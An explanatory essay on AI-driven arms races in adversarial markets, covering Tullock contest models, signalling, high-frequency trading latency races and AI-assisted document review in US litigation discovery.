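# Arms races between AI users on opposite sides of a market

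## Contests, signals and when cheaper effort saves nothing

After an American hospital treats an insured patient, it sends the insurer a claim, and the insurer decides whether to pay. If the insurer refuses, the hospital can appeal. Both can now use AI for this work. The hospital's language model reads the patient's chart and drafts the appeal, while the insurer's model checks the claim against the policy and drafts the refusal. Each side has a good reason to buy such a tool, because it speeds up the writing and going without one risks losing money. But the tools don't increase the payment in dispute, so any money one side gains by using them comes from the other.

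In what economists call a contest, parties spend effort to win a prize, and each party's chance of winning depends on how its effort compares with that of its rivals. The prize may be a job, a legal settlement, an advertising slot or an insurance payment. Adversarial markets are markets in which contests decide who gets what. In some, two parties face each other directly, as plaintiff and defendant do. In others, many rivals compete before a third party, as job applicants do before an employer who has to read whatever they send. When AI lets everyone do the same work with less effort, the parties could produce as much as before and keep the savings, or they could produce more. In an arms race, each side's adoption of a tool gives the other side more reason to adopt one or spend more, and the savings may be gone by the end.

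Most business rivalry also improves what customers get. Two bakers on one street take customers from each other, but their effort makes the bread better. In *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, Corchón separates situations in which people trade or produce things from situations in which they fight over who owns them, for instance by hiring lawyers. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine both rivals halving their effort. The bakers' customers would get worse bread. If the hospital and the insurer each wrote half as much about the same claim, the insurer would probably pay about the same share of it, and their staff would save time.

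The test is not always conclusive. An advertisement may tell buyers something they wanted to know, and a lawyer's brief may help a judge decide a case correctly. A large profit does not prove waste either. *Rent Seeking* describes an entrepreneur who is the first to sell a new product and charges a monopoly price for it. Textbooks count the sales lost to the high price as a social cost, even though, for the time being, nobody would make the product without the entrepreneur.

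### The cost of fighting over a transfer

The argument that such fights waste resources began with a puzzle about monopoly. Economists had long condemned monopolies and tariffs, but when they started to measure the damage in the 1950s, they found almost none. In 1954, Arnold Harberger estimated the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07% of national product. Gordon Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) took up the puzzle, quoting Robert Mundell's worry that such figures would lead someone to conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

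The usual calculation of the harm from monopoly counted only the sales that a monopolist's high price prevented. It treated the monopolist's profit as a transfer, meaning money that moves from one party to another without using up resources. Tullock objected that people spend real resources to obtain transfers. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), he gave the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if it drove its rivals out, and could drive them out for $99. The firm would spend the $99 and its books would show a profit of $1. A statistician would then conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered, even though securing it had used up $99 of resources.

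Theft works the same way. The thief invests in tools and the householder in locks, although the theft itself only transfers money from one person to another. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, stress that the loss occurs before the theft, while many would-be thieves are planning and preparing, including those who will get nothing.

Anne Krueger, who did not cite Tullock's paper, reached much the same result seven years later and named the activity rent seeking. A rent here is a gain that exists only because access to something is restricted. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger looked at countries where governments rationed imports by licence. Some governments gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, so a firm with idle machines could still profit by expanding its factory to get more licences. Krueger estimated that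 all such rents in India were worth 7.3% of national income in 1964, and that import licences in Turkey were worth about 15% of national product in 1968.

Those percentages are the size of the prizes. Krueger inferred that firms competed hard for them, and said that direct measures of the competition were difficult or impossible to find. More than forty years later, Hillman and Long describe the same difficulty, because outsiders can rarely see what contestants spent and winners tend to credit their own competence. The field therefore relies heavily on formal models to estimate rent dissipation, the share of a prize's value that the parties use up trying to win it. Early writers assumed that this share was 100%, but in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980, Tullock argued that it need not be.

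### The Tullock contest

The model that came out of that work is short. Several parties, n of them, compete for a prize worth V. Each produces some amount of effort, which for a hospital might be pages of argument, and each page costs c. A party that produces x pages wins with a probability equal to its share of all the pages:

chance of winning = x / (total effort of all parties)

It is like buying lottery tickets, where more tickets improve the chance of winning but never guarantee it. Corchón notes that the same fraction can also represent a party's share of the prize, which suits a disputed bill that the two sides settle somewhere in the middle.

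Write Y for the total effort of a party's rivals. The party's expected gain is V·x/(x + Y) − c·x. One more page raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so it keeps writing until the value of that small improvement has fallen to the cost of a page:

V·Y / (x + Y)² = c

If all parties are alike, the rivals together produce (n − 1)x pages and everyone together produces nx. Putting these in gives x = V(n − 1)/(n²c). To find what each party spends, multiply by the cost of a page:

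spending per party = c·x = V(n − 1)/n²

Each party's total spending does not depend on c, the cost per page. If pages become ten times cheaper, each party writes ten times as many and spends the same amount.

Two parties dispute a payment of 100. If each page costs 1 to write, each side writes 25 pages, spends 25 and wins half the time, so each can expect to gain 50 − 25 = 25. If AI cuts the cost to 0.1 per page, each side writes 250 pages and still spends 25, so its odds and expected gain are unchanged. In both cases, the two sides together spend 50, half the disputed payment.

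The result depends on the assumption that only the ratio of the parties' efforts matters. Corchón also lists formulas in which the outcome depends on the absolute gap between their efforts, and with those a fall in cost can change what people spend. Spending also depends on how strongly effort affects the outcome. In the general version of Tullock's formula, each party's effort is raised to a power, and when that power is one half, two equal parties spend 12.5 each instead of 25. At the other extreme, the highest spender always wins, and Hillman and Long show that two equal parties then use up the entire prize on average. AI could therefore raise or lower spending if it changed how decisions are made. A screening system that ranked every document finely and left nothing to luck would push a contest towards that extreme, regardless of the cost per page.

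### Why both sides adopt anyway

Suppose only the hospital gets the tool, so its pages cost 0.1 each and the insurer's still cost 1. If we write the condition above for each side with its own cost and divide one equation by the other, we find that both sides still spend the same amount. The hospital therefore writes ten pages for each of the insurer's and wins 10 times in 11 (91%). The insurer writes 8.3 pages and the hospital 83, and each spends 8.3. After that spending, the hospital can expect to gain 82.6 and the insurer 0.8.

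Total spending has dropped from 50 to 16.5 because both sides have cut back. The insurer is discouraged, since an extra page makes little difference against so many from the hospital, and the hospital can then do less too. Anyone who measured the effect of AI at this point would report a large saving, and the hospital would report a great success. But when the insurer buys the tool too, each side's spending goes back up to 25, which wipes out the saving.

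Suppose the tool also costs 10 to adopt, and each side sees whether the other has adopted it before deciding how much to write. The table shows each side's expected payoff after any spending on the tool, with the hospital's figure first.

| | Insurer does not adopt | Insurer adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital does not adopt** | 25 and 25 | 0.8 and 72.6 |
| **Hospital adopts** | 72.6 and 0.8 | 15 and 15 |

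The hospital does better by adopting the tool whether the insurer adopts it (15 against 0.8) or not (72.6 against 25). The insurer faces the same choice, so both adopt and end with 15, although both would have had 25 if neither had adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves them all worse off. Part of the 20 they pay in fees is a transfer to the company that sells the software, and the rest covers the resources the company used to supply it.

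The dilemma depends on the price. The first side to adopt gains 57.6 before the fee, while the second gains 24.2, the same amount it lost when the first side adopted. If the fee is below 24.2, both sides buy. If it is between 24.2 and 57.6, one side buys and the other accepts its loss. An expensive tool can therefore give one side an advantage for years, until a fall in price leads the other side to buy it too and the advantage disappears.

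Real disputes also run over several rounds, with refusals, appeals and further appeals. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove that when two equal players fight a series of battles for one prize, their total effort always stays below the prize's value. In a best-of-many series or a tug-of-war it stays well below, even if the contest can go on forever, because a player who falls behind gets discouraged and the leader can then make less effort.

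Total spending on effort comes close to the value of the prize only when the leader still has reason to try and the lead can always change hands, as in a tug-of-war that chance keeps resetting to the start. Deng and colleagues suggest competition over emerging technologies as an example. Two sides that keep overtaking each other with newer AI models could be in the same position, in which case fast progress in the tools would itself keep spending high.

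### More entrants, and more to read

A lawsuit normally has two sides, but a job can have any number of applicants. By the formula above, n rivals together spend V(n − 1)/n. Two rivals spend 50% of the prize's value, ten spend 90% (9 each on a prize of 100), and a hundred spend 99%. Each rival spends less as the field grows, because each has a smaller chance of winning, but the total approaches the full value of the prize.

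AI reduces what people give up to enter a contest, as well as the effort each page takes. When n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each can expect to gain V/n², net of effort. In Corchón's model, people enter until that gain is no better than what they could earn by doing something productive instead. If entering means giving up earnings of 25, two people enter a contest for a prize of 100. If a tool cuts the time so much that entering means giving up only 1, ten people enter.

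Effort spent inside the contest then rises from 50 to 90, while the earnings that entrants gave up fall from 50 to 10. The total is 100 in both cases, because with free entry the whole prize is used up, and cheaper entry only changes the split between effort and lost earnings. Hillman and Long give several reasons why real contests may use up less of the prize: some rivals want it more than others, people dislike risk, and contestants often do not know how many rivals they face, which in many of the models makes them spend less.

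These sums leave out the reader's time. In the two-party example, the parties still spend 50 when pages get cheaper, but they produce 500 pages instead of 50. If a judge or clerk spends time worth 0.1 on each page, the cost of reading rises from 5 to 50. This is third-party load, the work a contest imposes on people outside it. In hiring, the reader is the employer, whose screening (sorting what comes in) grows with every extra application. An employer who could do without AI when applicants wrote by hand has a reason to buy it once applicants use AI. The arms race can therefore spread from writers to readers even when they aren't competing for the same prize.

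### Effort that carries information

So far, effort has been useful only for winning, but an employer can often also learn something about an applicant from it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how this can happen even when the effort is otherwise useless. Employers cannot see directly how good an applicant is, but they can see acts such as finishing a degree or writing a careful letter. If such an act is easier for good applicants than for poor ones, it is a signal of the applicant's quality.

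Two applicants want the same job, which is worth 2 units of effort to either of them. A properly tailored letter takes the strong applicant 1 unit, because she knows the field and has relevant things to say. It would take the weak applicant 3. The strong applicant writes the letter and comes out 1 unit ahead, while the weak one doesn't write one because it would take more effort than the job is worth. The employer receives one tailored letter and hires its author without reading it for its content. The effort that went into the letter has only shown the employer which applicant is stronger.

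Now suppose a language model can write tailored letters with no effort from the applicants. Both applicants send one, and the employer, unable to tell them apart, picks at random. The strong applicant's expected gain is still 1 (a one-half chance at 2, with no effort to subtract), while the weak applicant's rises from zero to 1. The employer used to get the strong applicant every time and now gets her half the time. The applicants save 1 in effort, but if a strong hire is worth over 2 more to the employer than a weak one, the employer's expected loss is larger than that saving.

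In a pure Tullock contest, making effort easier saves contestants nothing, but it doesn't make the outcome worse either. Here it does save applicants effort, but it worsens the choice of who gets hired.

The signal works only if a letter costs the weak applicant more than it can be expected to bring in. That expected gain is 1 here, since two applicants who both write each have half a chance at a job worth 2. If AI cut the strong applicant's cost to 0.1 and the weak one's to 2.1, the letter would work as well as before at a tenth of the cost, and everyone could welcome the tool. But a tool that writes well for anybody helps bad writers most. In the example, the signal fails once the weak applicant's cost falls from 3 to below 1. Economists have since tested this prediction on records from Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for contract work.

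In *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, Wang (2025) combines signals and a fixed number of places in a model of research assistants who work for professors in the hope of a recommendation to a doctoral programme. AI makes all the assistants more productive, so more of them have strong-looking records, but the programmes have no more places than before. The same record therefore brings a smaller chance of admission, and the assistants can end up worse off even though they get more done.

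Professors also can no longer tell from polished routine work who did the thinking. Wang calls this "effort laundering" and expects them to base their letters on what they can watch an assistant do and on creative work that AI cannot easily supply. This is a model without data on actual admissions, but its prediction about what readers do next is still useful. When one signal stops being informative, they look for another that is still difficult to fake, and the new one may be harder on applicants.

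### When the gains do not cancel

The most pessimistic version of the argument assumes that effort benefits only the party who makes it. If effort also benefits others, the same arithmetic implies a public gain. Two research teams competing for a grant or a patent also spend a sum that does not depend on c, the cost of a unit of effort, so when AI makes their work ten times cheaper, they do ten times as much of it for the same money, and the public gets the results. Corchón concludes that a planner who cared about welfare would stop many contests that produce nothing useful and might subsidise many that do.

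Claims, lawsuits and applications lie somewhere between these cases. A page that points the judge to the decisive document improves the judgment, but the two-hundredth page probably doesn't, and it may make that document harder to find.

A ceiling on output also preserves the saving. Suppose the rules allow each side 25 pages, which is what each wrote before AI. When a page costs 0.1, both would like to write more but cannot, so each spends 2.5 instead of 25 and can expect 47.5. If only the hospital adopts AI, it still writes 25 pages and wins half the time, so the insurer loses nothing. With the fee of 10, both sides adopt and each ends with 37.5, which is better than the 25 they had at the start, whereas adopting without the ceiling would leave both worse off.

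Some contests have a built-in limit on effort, such as an oral hearing that lasts an hour. In others, page limits, caps on the number of applications and filing fees are meant to restrain effort. But a page limit doesn't stop participants from shifting their effort elsewhere, such as into expert reports.

The last exception concerns people whom high costs had kept out of the contest. When a contest has more than two parties, those with high costs may do best to make no effort. For example, if two rivals each pay 1 per page, Corchón's condition implies that a third who would have to pay 2 or more stays out. With only two parties, a small fixed cost of taking part has the same effect.

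Corchón also describes a contest in which one side starts with a better chance than the other, and that head start can represent the merits of the case. Imagine a patient without a lawyer, whose appeal against a refused claim of 100 would succeed 80% of the time on its merits. A page of argument costs the patient 10 and the insurer 1. Because the insurer can argue more cheaply, the patient would win only 29% of the time and could expect to gain 8.2 after paying for the argument. If the time and worry of lodging the appeal are equivalent to losing another 10, the patient gives up and the insurer keeps the money.

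If the patient gets a tool that lowers the cost of a page to 1, both sides face equal costs. Their efforts then offset each other exactly and the outcome depends on the merits, so the patient wins 80% of the time and each side spends 16. Rent dissipation is worse than before, because there was previously no contest and nothing was spent, while this contest uses up 42, including the cost of lodging. But people who think insurers should pay valid claims will consider the change an improvement.

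The same tool also helps a patient whose appeal deserves to succeed only 20% of the time. At equal costs, that patient can expect 4, which is less than the 10 it costs to lodge the appeal, and so still doesn't appeal. If AI also lodges the appeal and brings that cost below 4, patients will lodge weak appeals as well as strong ones. The net gain then depends on how many of each the old costs had deterred.

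## Trading: the speed race among machines since 2005

Financial exchanges are among the few places where outsiders can observe a contest closely, because their computers log every message with a precise time and the price a few seconds later shows roughly what the winner gained. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most transactions in the 1990s, but by 2021 nearly all major markets were electronic. The exchanges' records and the early shift to machines let economists measure machines competing with each other years before language models reached hiring or the courts.

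Most of those machines followed fixed rules, such as buying one product when the price of a closely related one rises, and did not learn. Some firms built the rules into chips because ordinary software was too slow. Every firm knew the rules, so they competed to carry them out first.

### How a stale quote starts a race

A market maker is a firm that offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small difference between its two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker in New York trades a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, offering to buy 1,000 units at $100.00 each or sell 1,000 at $100.02. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index suddenly rises by the equivalent of 10 cents. The fund is now worth about $100.11, but until the market maker withdraws its offer, anyone can buy the 1,000 units at $100.02 each and gain about $90.

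Ten trading firms see the public Chicago price at the same moment. One of them, the market maker, sends an instruction to cancel its offer, while the other nine send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the market maker avoids a loss only if its cancellation arrives first. If all ten firms are equally fast, that happens one time in ten, and the market maker loses $81 on average. Traders call the other firms' strategy latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives.

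Speed is worth buying on either side. A firm with a quicker line to Chicago wins every race until the others buy one too. Each firm then wins one race in ten, as before, and the stake is still $90. The market maker recovers its losses from its other customers. If a jump like this happens once for every 100 ordinary trades of 1,000 units, the market maker has to charge about 81 cents more on each of those trades.

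In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the design of the exchanges. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one, so somebody collects the $90 even when all the firms have the same news and equipment.

### Chicago against New York

Budish and colleagues studied the real versions of these two products. Over longer periods the future and the fund move together, but at intervals of a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) the correlation disappears. In 2005, the median exploitable price gap lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7, yet the profit from each opportunity had stayed constant, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight* summary of the work. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

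Competition among trading firms shortened the time in which they could profit from price gaps between Chicago and New York, but it didn't reduce the profit as competition normally would. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for the typical gap in 2005 but far too slow six years later, so it would have had to buy much faster equipment just to keep earning the same amount. New York prices caught up with Chicago about 90 milliseconds sooner, but that probably made no difference to investors' plans.

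Trading firms used microwave links between cities, fibre-optic cables under oceans, and space beside the exchanges or on their roofs. By 2021, firms were measuring time in billionths of a second, and the press was reporting on dedicated satellite links.

### What the failed orders showed

One pair of products is weak evidence about the whole market, and the usual data made it difficult to study more of it. An order that arrives too late never changes the exchange's list of outstanding offers, so the standard records omit it, and without these losing orders researchers can't tell a race from an ordinary trade.

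Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used a fuller record. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator where two of them worked, had requested it from the London Stock Exchange under its legal powers. It held 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering the 350 largest British companies and including the replies sent when a firm had been too late.

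Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the messages came too close together for one sender to be reacting to the other. The maximum gap between messages varied but never exceeded 500 microseconds (millionths of a second). In a typical share from the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, two relevant messages would come that close together by chance three or four times a day. The researchers found 537 races a day, about one a minute.

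The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. About 4% of the time, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

The average race was worth about £2 to the winner, and the winner lost money in about one in five. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. Firms cancelled their stale quotes in time in only about 10% of races, and in roughly 70% nobody tried to. Slower firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the quotes that the racers hit. Both sides have a reason to buy speed, but many of the firms posting quotes had given up on racing and could stay in business by charging a wider spread.

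The cost to investors was 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 if it is spread only over trading outside the races. A basis point is a hundredth of 1%, so at the higher rate someone buying £10,000 of shares would pay about 53 pence. The effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade immediately, averaged just over 3 basis points, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make such trading 17% cheaper.

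These results depend on how close in time two messages must be to count as a race. The table gives the baseline and the two ends of the range that Aquilina and colleagues highlight.

| Maximum time between messages | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all volume | Cost on trades outside races (basis points) | Saving if races ended | Worldwide profits, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.22 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
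| Baseline (varies, up to 500 microseconds) | 537 | 21% | 0.53 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 1.31 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The longest window probably includes some firms that were responding to the first trade, so the top row is the safer minimum estimate. The worldwide figures are rougher than the rest because they apply rates from nine weeks in London to share trading everywhere, without adjusting for differences between exchanges. They also leave out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place.

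The $4.8 billion is the prize the firms competed for. The contest formula suggests that a few evenly matched rivals would spend most of it, but nobody has measured how much the firms spent on cables and engineers, and the message data don't include their accounts.

The race puts little load on third parties, because an exchange rejects late orders automatically. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space next to their machines, so they profit from the race and have little reason to want it to stop.

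### What automation was worth

The head of a lobby group for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", while the writer Michael Lewis called the market "rigged". Aquilina and colleagues think both views are partly right. Latency arbitrage costs too little to affect a household's retirement plans, but it matters to large investors and earns a few firms billions of dollars a year.

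The better defence of fast trading is that computers made trading much cheaper, which Aquilina and colleagues accept. But the studies they cite put most of the fall in costs between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when machines were replacing people, and the drop from 97 milliseconds to 7 came later. This timing doesn't prove that the later race was useless, since costs might have risen without it, but it is hard to argue that the last few microseconds produced savings that investors mostly already had.

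Speed can help investors in principle, because a market maker that could always cancel outdated quotes in time would have no losses on them to recover and could offer a narrower spread. But the firms trying to trade against those quotes buy the same speed. In the London data, firms offering quotes, even those among the fastest, lost money on trades inside races and made a modest profit outside them.

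"We are not nostalgic for the era of human-based trading," Budish said in Newswise's *Two from Chicago Booth Win AQR Insight Award for Research*. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders and processing them together in frequent batch auctions. This would keep the trading software but remove the reward for being a microsecond faster.

### When many firms make the same prediction

By 2026, trading firms were also competing on computing power. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes firms training their own language models to help find useful signals in messy material such as satellite images. In October 2026, Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* reported growing spending on AI laboratories and academic research.

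Competition can reduce the total profit available from a prediction, but not from a speed advantage. A stale quote is worth $90 however many firms chase it. But if a firm predicts that a share will rise from $100 to $102 and starts buying, its own orders push the price up. When ten firms make the same prediction, most of the rise may be over before the last of them has bought anything.

Some early successes look easy to copy because any rival can use the same model to read the same news. For example, *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use language models, reports that Lopez-Lira and Tang found ChatGPT could predict short-term share returns from news headlines without special training in finance.

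Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, turn this erosion into a model. Investors call a return beyond the reward for bearing risk "alpha", and the model gives the time in which a newly discovered pattern loses half of it:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the rate at which the pattern fades by itself, and δ is the extra fading that AI traders cause by acting on it. δ rises with the number of firms using AI and with the similarity of their predictions. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives the pattern a half-life of 58 months without AI. They put the half-life at 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI and their predictions are fairly similar, which implies a δ of about 0.027 a month, more than twice θ.

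In Meng and Chen's model, once every firm uses AI, the excess returns only cover its cost. Firms keep investing anyway, because any firm that stops while its rivals upgrade falls behind. Meng and Chen also warn that firms using similar models may all sell at once. They point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated selling briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share values.

The general direction is plausible, but the numbers have little support. Meng and Chen tuned their simulated fund returns to match a fall in half-life from about 60 months to 18, so the simulation can't confirm that fall. Their formula for δ also divides by price impact (how much an order moves the price), so patterns disappear faster where trades move prices less, which seems backwards. The claim that firms end up with no net gain is based on the firm that only just finds AI worth buying. Since costs can differ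 between firms in the model, those with cheaper AI should still gain.

By contrast, the simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) learned to earn more than competition would allow. They had private information and learned by trial and error, without communicating. As they did so, prices came to reflect less of what they knew. Meng and Chen cite this work as a further reason for returns to shrink, although the simulated traders' profits did not shrink.

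Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In some markets, the traders learn to hold back and to respond aggressively if a price movement suggests that another trader has not. In others, they try bold trades, get unlucky and abandon them for good, even though the trades would have been profitable on average. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that behavior without agreement or intent isn't collusion. That distinction matters legally, but the traders earn the same extra profit either way.

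High profits would also attract new firms, and each newcomer would make it harder for the others to keep holding back. AI traders' profits may therefore depend on how easily new firms can enter the market, and data on real funds are needed to find out. Meng and Chen outline one test, which compares funds that already traded on text with other funds before and after each major language model came out. If their theory is right, the text-reading funds' excess returns should have fallen faster after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and their results should have become more alike.

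## Litigation discovery: from digital documents to AI review

American litigators also adopted automation, but more slowly than traders did and with far poorer records of the cost. Lawyers were searching digital files by keyword in the early 2000s, and about a decade later they began to use machine-learning software. Large law firms and their clients therefore had long experience with automated review before language models arrived.

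Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must search for relevant documents and hand them over. An employee who sues over unequal pay might ask the company for every email about salaries in the past five years. The company's lawyers search its files, decide which documents the request covers, and hold back any that are privileged, such as confidential legal advice. The documents found often determine whether a case settles and for how much. Many small cases, such as those over minor car accidents, involve no discovery.

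### Spending the other side's money

In discovery, a party can impose costs on its opponent, whereas in a Tullock contest each party pays only for its own effort. Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, trace this to two features of the American system. Each side mostly bears its own costs, so a request that takes an afternoon to write can give the other side months of work. The party that holds the documents also decides which ones are relevant, although it would prefer its opponent to find nothing useful.

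The requesting side can therefore ask for too much, and the responding side can bury one damaging email among thousands of irrelevant pages. Lawyers used such tactics long before email. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites an account of lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper so that their opponents would struggle to read them and feel sick.

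These tactics work because expected costs affect settlements. Suppose an employee sues for $100,000 and both sides think she has a 50% chance of winning. A trial would cost each side $10,000. The employee can expect $40,000 from a trial after costs, so she will accept any settlement above that. The company can expect to lose $60,000, so it will pay any settlement below that. If they split the difference, they settle for $50,000.

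Now the employee demands so many documents that the company's costs would rise to $30,000. The company will pay up to $80,000 to avoid a trial, and splitting the difference gives a settlement of $60,000. The employee has gained $10,000 without any new evidence. If the company responds with a flood of irrelevant files that raises the employee's costs to $30,000, the settlement returns to $50,000. Neither side has gained anything, but a trial would now cost them a combined $60,000 instead of $20,000, and whatever they spend on review before settling is lost.

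### Paper, email and keyword search

When companies kept records on paper, lawyers and their assistants went through boxes and filing cabinets one document at a time. Engstrom and Engstrom's *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* cites an estimate from 2000 that discovery accounted for as much as a third to a half of total costs in cases that used it actively.

The volume of digital files began rising steadily in the 1990s. Documents became almost free to write, copy and keep, but somebody still had to read each one before handing it over. The cost of reviewing each document therefore changed little, and the total cost rose with the number of documents. In Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), large companies reported handing over an average of nearly 5 million pages in major cases that went to trial in 2008.

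Keyword search saved money by leaving most files unread. Lawyers chose a list of words and looked only at documents that contained them. This lowered the average cost per document collected, but each document a lawyer read cost as much as before. The searches also missed many relevant documents. Engstrom and Gelbach cite a suggestion that they may find as little as a quarter of them. Law firms also sent some of the reading to cheaper contract lawyers, including some abroad.

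*Where the Money Goes* (RAND, 2012) examined 57 cases at eight very large companies and found that reading documents was still the main expense. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, compared with 19% for processing the files and 8% for collecting them. The companies were not a representative sample, but the limits RAND found on human reading apply anywhere. The highest claimed review speed was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds per document. In that time, a trained speed reader can skim about a page and a half and understand half of it.

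Human review wasn't very consistent either. In one test that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with the same training and instructions judged the same 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. One team marked 23% of the groups as relevant and another marked 54%.

### Software that learns from lawyers

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, replaces most of this reading. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the labels and scores the rest. The lawyers then correct some of its choices and rerun it until its decisions mostly match theirs.

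None of the eight companies RAND studied used TAR for review, partly because nobody knew whether judges would accept it. In February 2012, Judge Andrew Peck of the federal court in Manhattan approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a suit by five women against an advertising group. He told lawyers that they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery* calls his decision the first formal judicial approval of the method.

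TAR sharply reduced the cost per document. RAND cites a study by Equivio, a software company, in which TAR would have saved about 80% of the lawyers' review hours. In a 2014 tax case, an expert testified that TAR would cut a discovery bill from $500,000 to $80,000. According to the studies that Engstrom and Gelbach review, TAR finds at least as many relevant documents as people do and flags fewer irrelevant ones.

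With RAND's cost shares, an 80% saving on review would cut the total bill by 58%, not counting the cost of the software. The bill would return to its old level if the number of documents then grew to 2.4 times what it was and the other costs rose in proportion.

Nobody seems to have measured whether that happened. Engstrom and Gelbach report a survey in which 54% of companies had used TAR by 2018, and a study in which lawyers at large firms spent only 4.1% of their billed hours on document review between 2012 and 2015. The second figure leaves out the hours of contract lawyers and outside vendors, who had taken over part of the work, so it doesn't necessarily mean a large saving.

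### Language models as reviewers

Lawyers describe what the other side has asked for, and a language model judges each document against that description, without needing a labelled sample first. LinkedIn used such a tool, Relativity aiR, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a case in the federal court for Northern California. The tool made the final decisions on which documents to hand over, and people checked samples of its work.

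The plaintiffs objected, and in 2026 a magistrate judge sided with LinkedIn. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the judge treated the tool as a form of TAR and held it to the same standard of reasonableness as any other method. Language models thus received, early in their use, the kind of approval that TAR received only after years.

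How much they save compared with TAR is less clear. National Law Review's *Does the LLMperor Have New Clothes* points out that a model's general knowledge is little help when the right answer depends on names, dates and legal issues particular to one case. Litigators report faster work. One quoted in Karp (2026), *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases*, says AI can find the conflicts in a thousand documents early in a case, which would take a paralegal or junior lawyer several weeks. But most of the lawyers Karp quotes say cases move no faster, because courts set the schedule.

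### More work for the same outcome

Curl and colleagues expect extra work to use up the savings. They distinguish the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and reviewed documents, from the outcomes clients want, such as a good settlement. AI makes outputs cheaper, but where the outcome depends on doing better than the opponent, both sides produce more, and clients pay about as much as before for the same result. Lawyers who bill by the hour have another reason to fill the time they save with more work.

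This is the Tullock result applied to law, but discovery could be worse than that model suggests. The main restraint on excessive requests is that the requesting party must read the documents it receives, and AI weakens that restraint by making them cheap to review.

Curl and colleagues draw their main lesson from the history of discovery. They admit that the evidence is limited and that it is hard to tell what digitization caused. Much of their argument depends on three figures, all of which have problems.

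They use the estimate from 2000, which puts discovery at a third to a half of litigation costs when parties use it. Later figures are lower. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed a random sample of lawyers whose cases had ended in late 2008. Engstrom and Gelbach report that discovery made up 20% of costs for the median plaintiff and 27% for the median defendant, or about $3,000 and $5,400. In the largest cases, it can reach three-quarters. The share is also a poor measure of savings, because it stays the same if discovery and other litigation costs fall by the same proportion.

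Large companies' average litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, according to the Lawyers for Civil Justice survey. Three business groups designed the survey while they were campaigning for narrower discovery, and fewer than 20% of the Fortune 200, the largest American companies, answered any of it. Curl and colleagues describe the figures as costs in cases with over $250,000 in legal fees, but in the survey they are each company's total spending on outside litigation, which includes much besides discovery.

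The rise may still be real. Among the 20 companies that supplied data for the full period, average costs rose even more, from $66 million to $140 million. Among 14 that reported costs as a share of revenue, the share rose by 78%, so company growth alone doesn't explain the higher costs.

The estimate that parties produce over a thousand pages for each page used at trial matches the same survey, which reports that parties in the average major trial handed over 4,980,441 pages and marked 4,772 as exhibits. But a page can prompt a settlement or lead to a witness without becoming an exhibit, and the ratio doesn't show whether one side asked for too much or the other overwhelmed it with documents.

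All of these figures also predate the first court approval of TAR, and come from a period when documents had become cheap to create but were still expensive to read. AI makes reading cheap too, so this history doesn't rule out a fall in total costs.

Newer evidence is inconclusive. Curl and colleagues report that the median partner at a large firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, up 5.1% in a year, but an hourly rate doesn't show how many hours a case takes. Karp's 2026 interviews contain no totals. Better data may have to come from the courts. The legal scholar Alexandra Lahav has proposed that courts log discovery requests so that researchers can count them.

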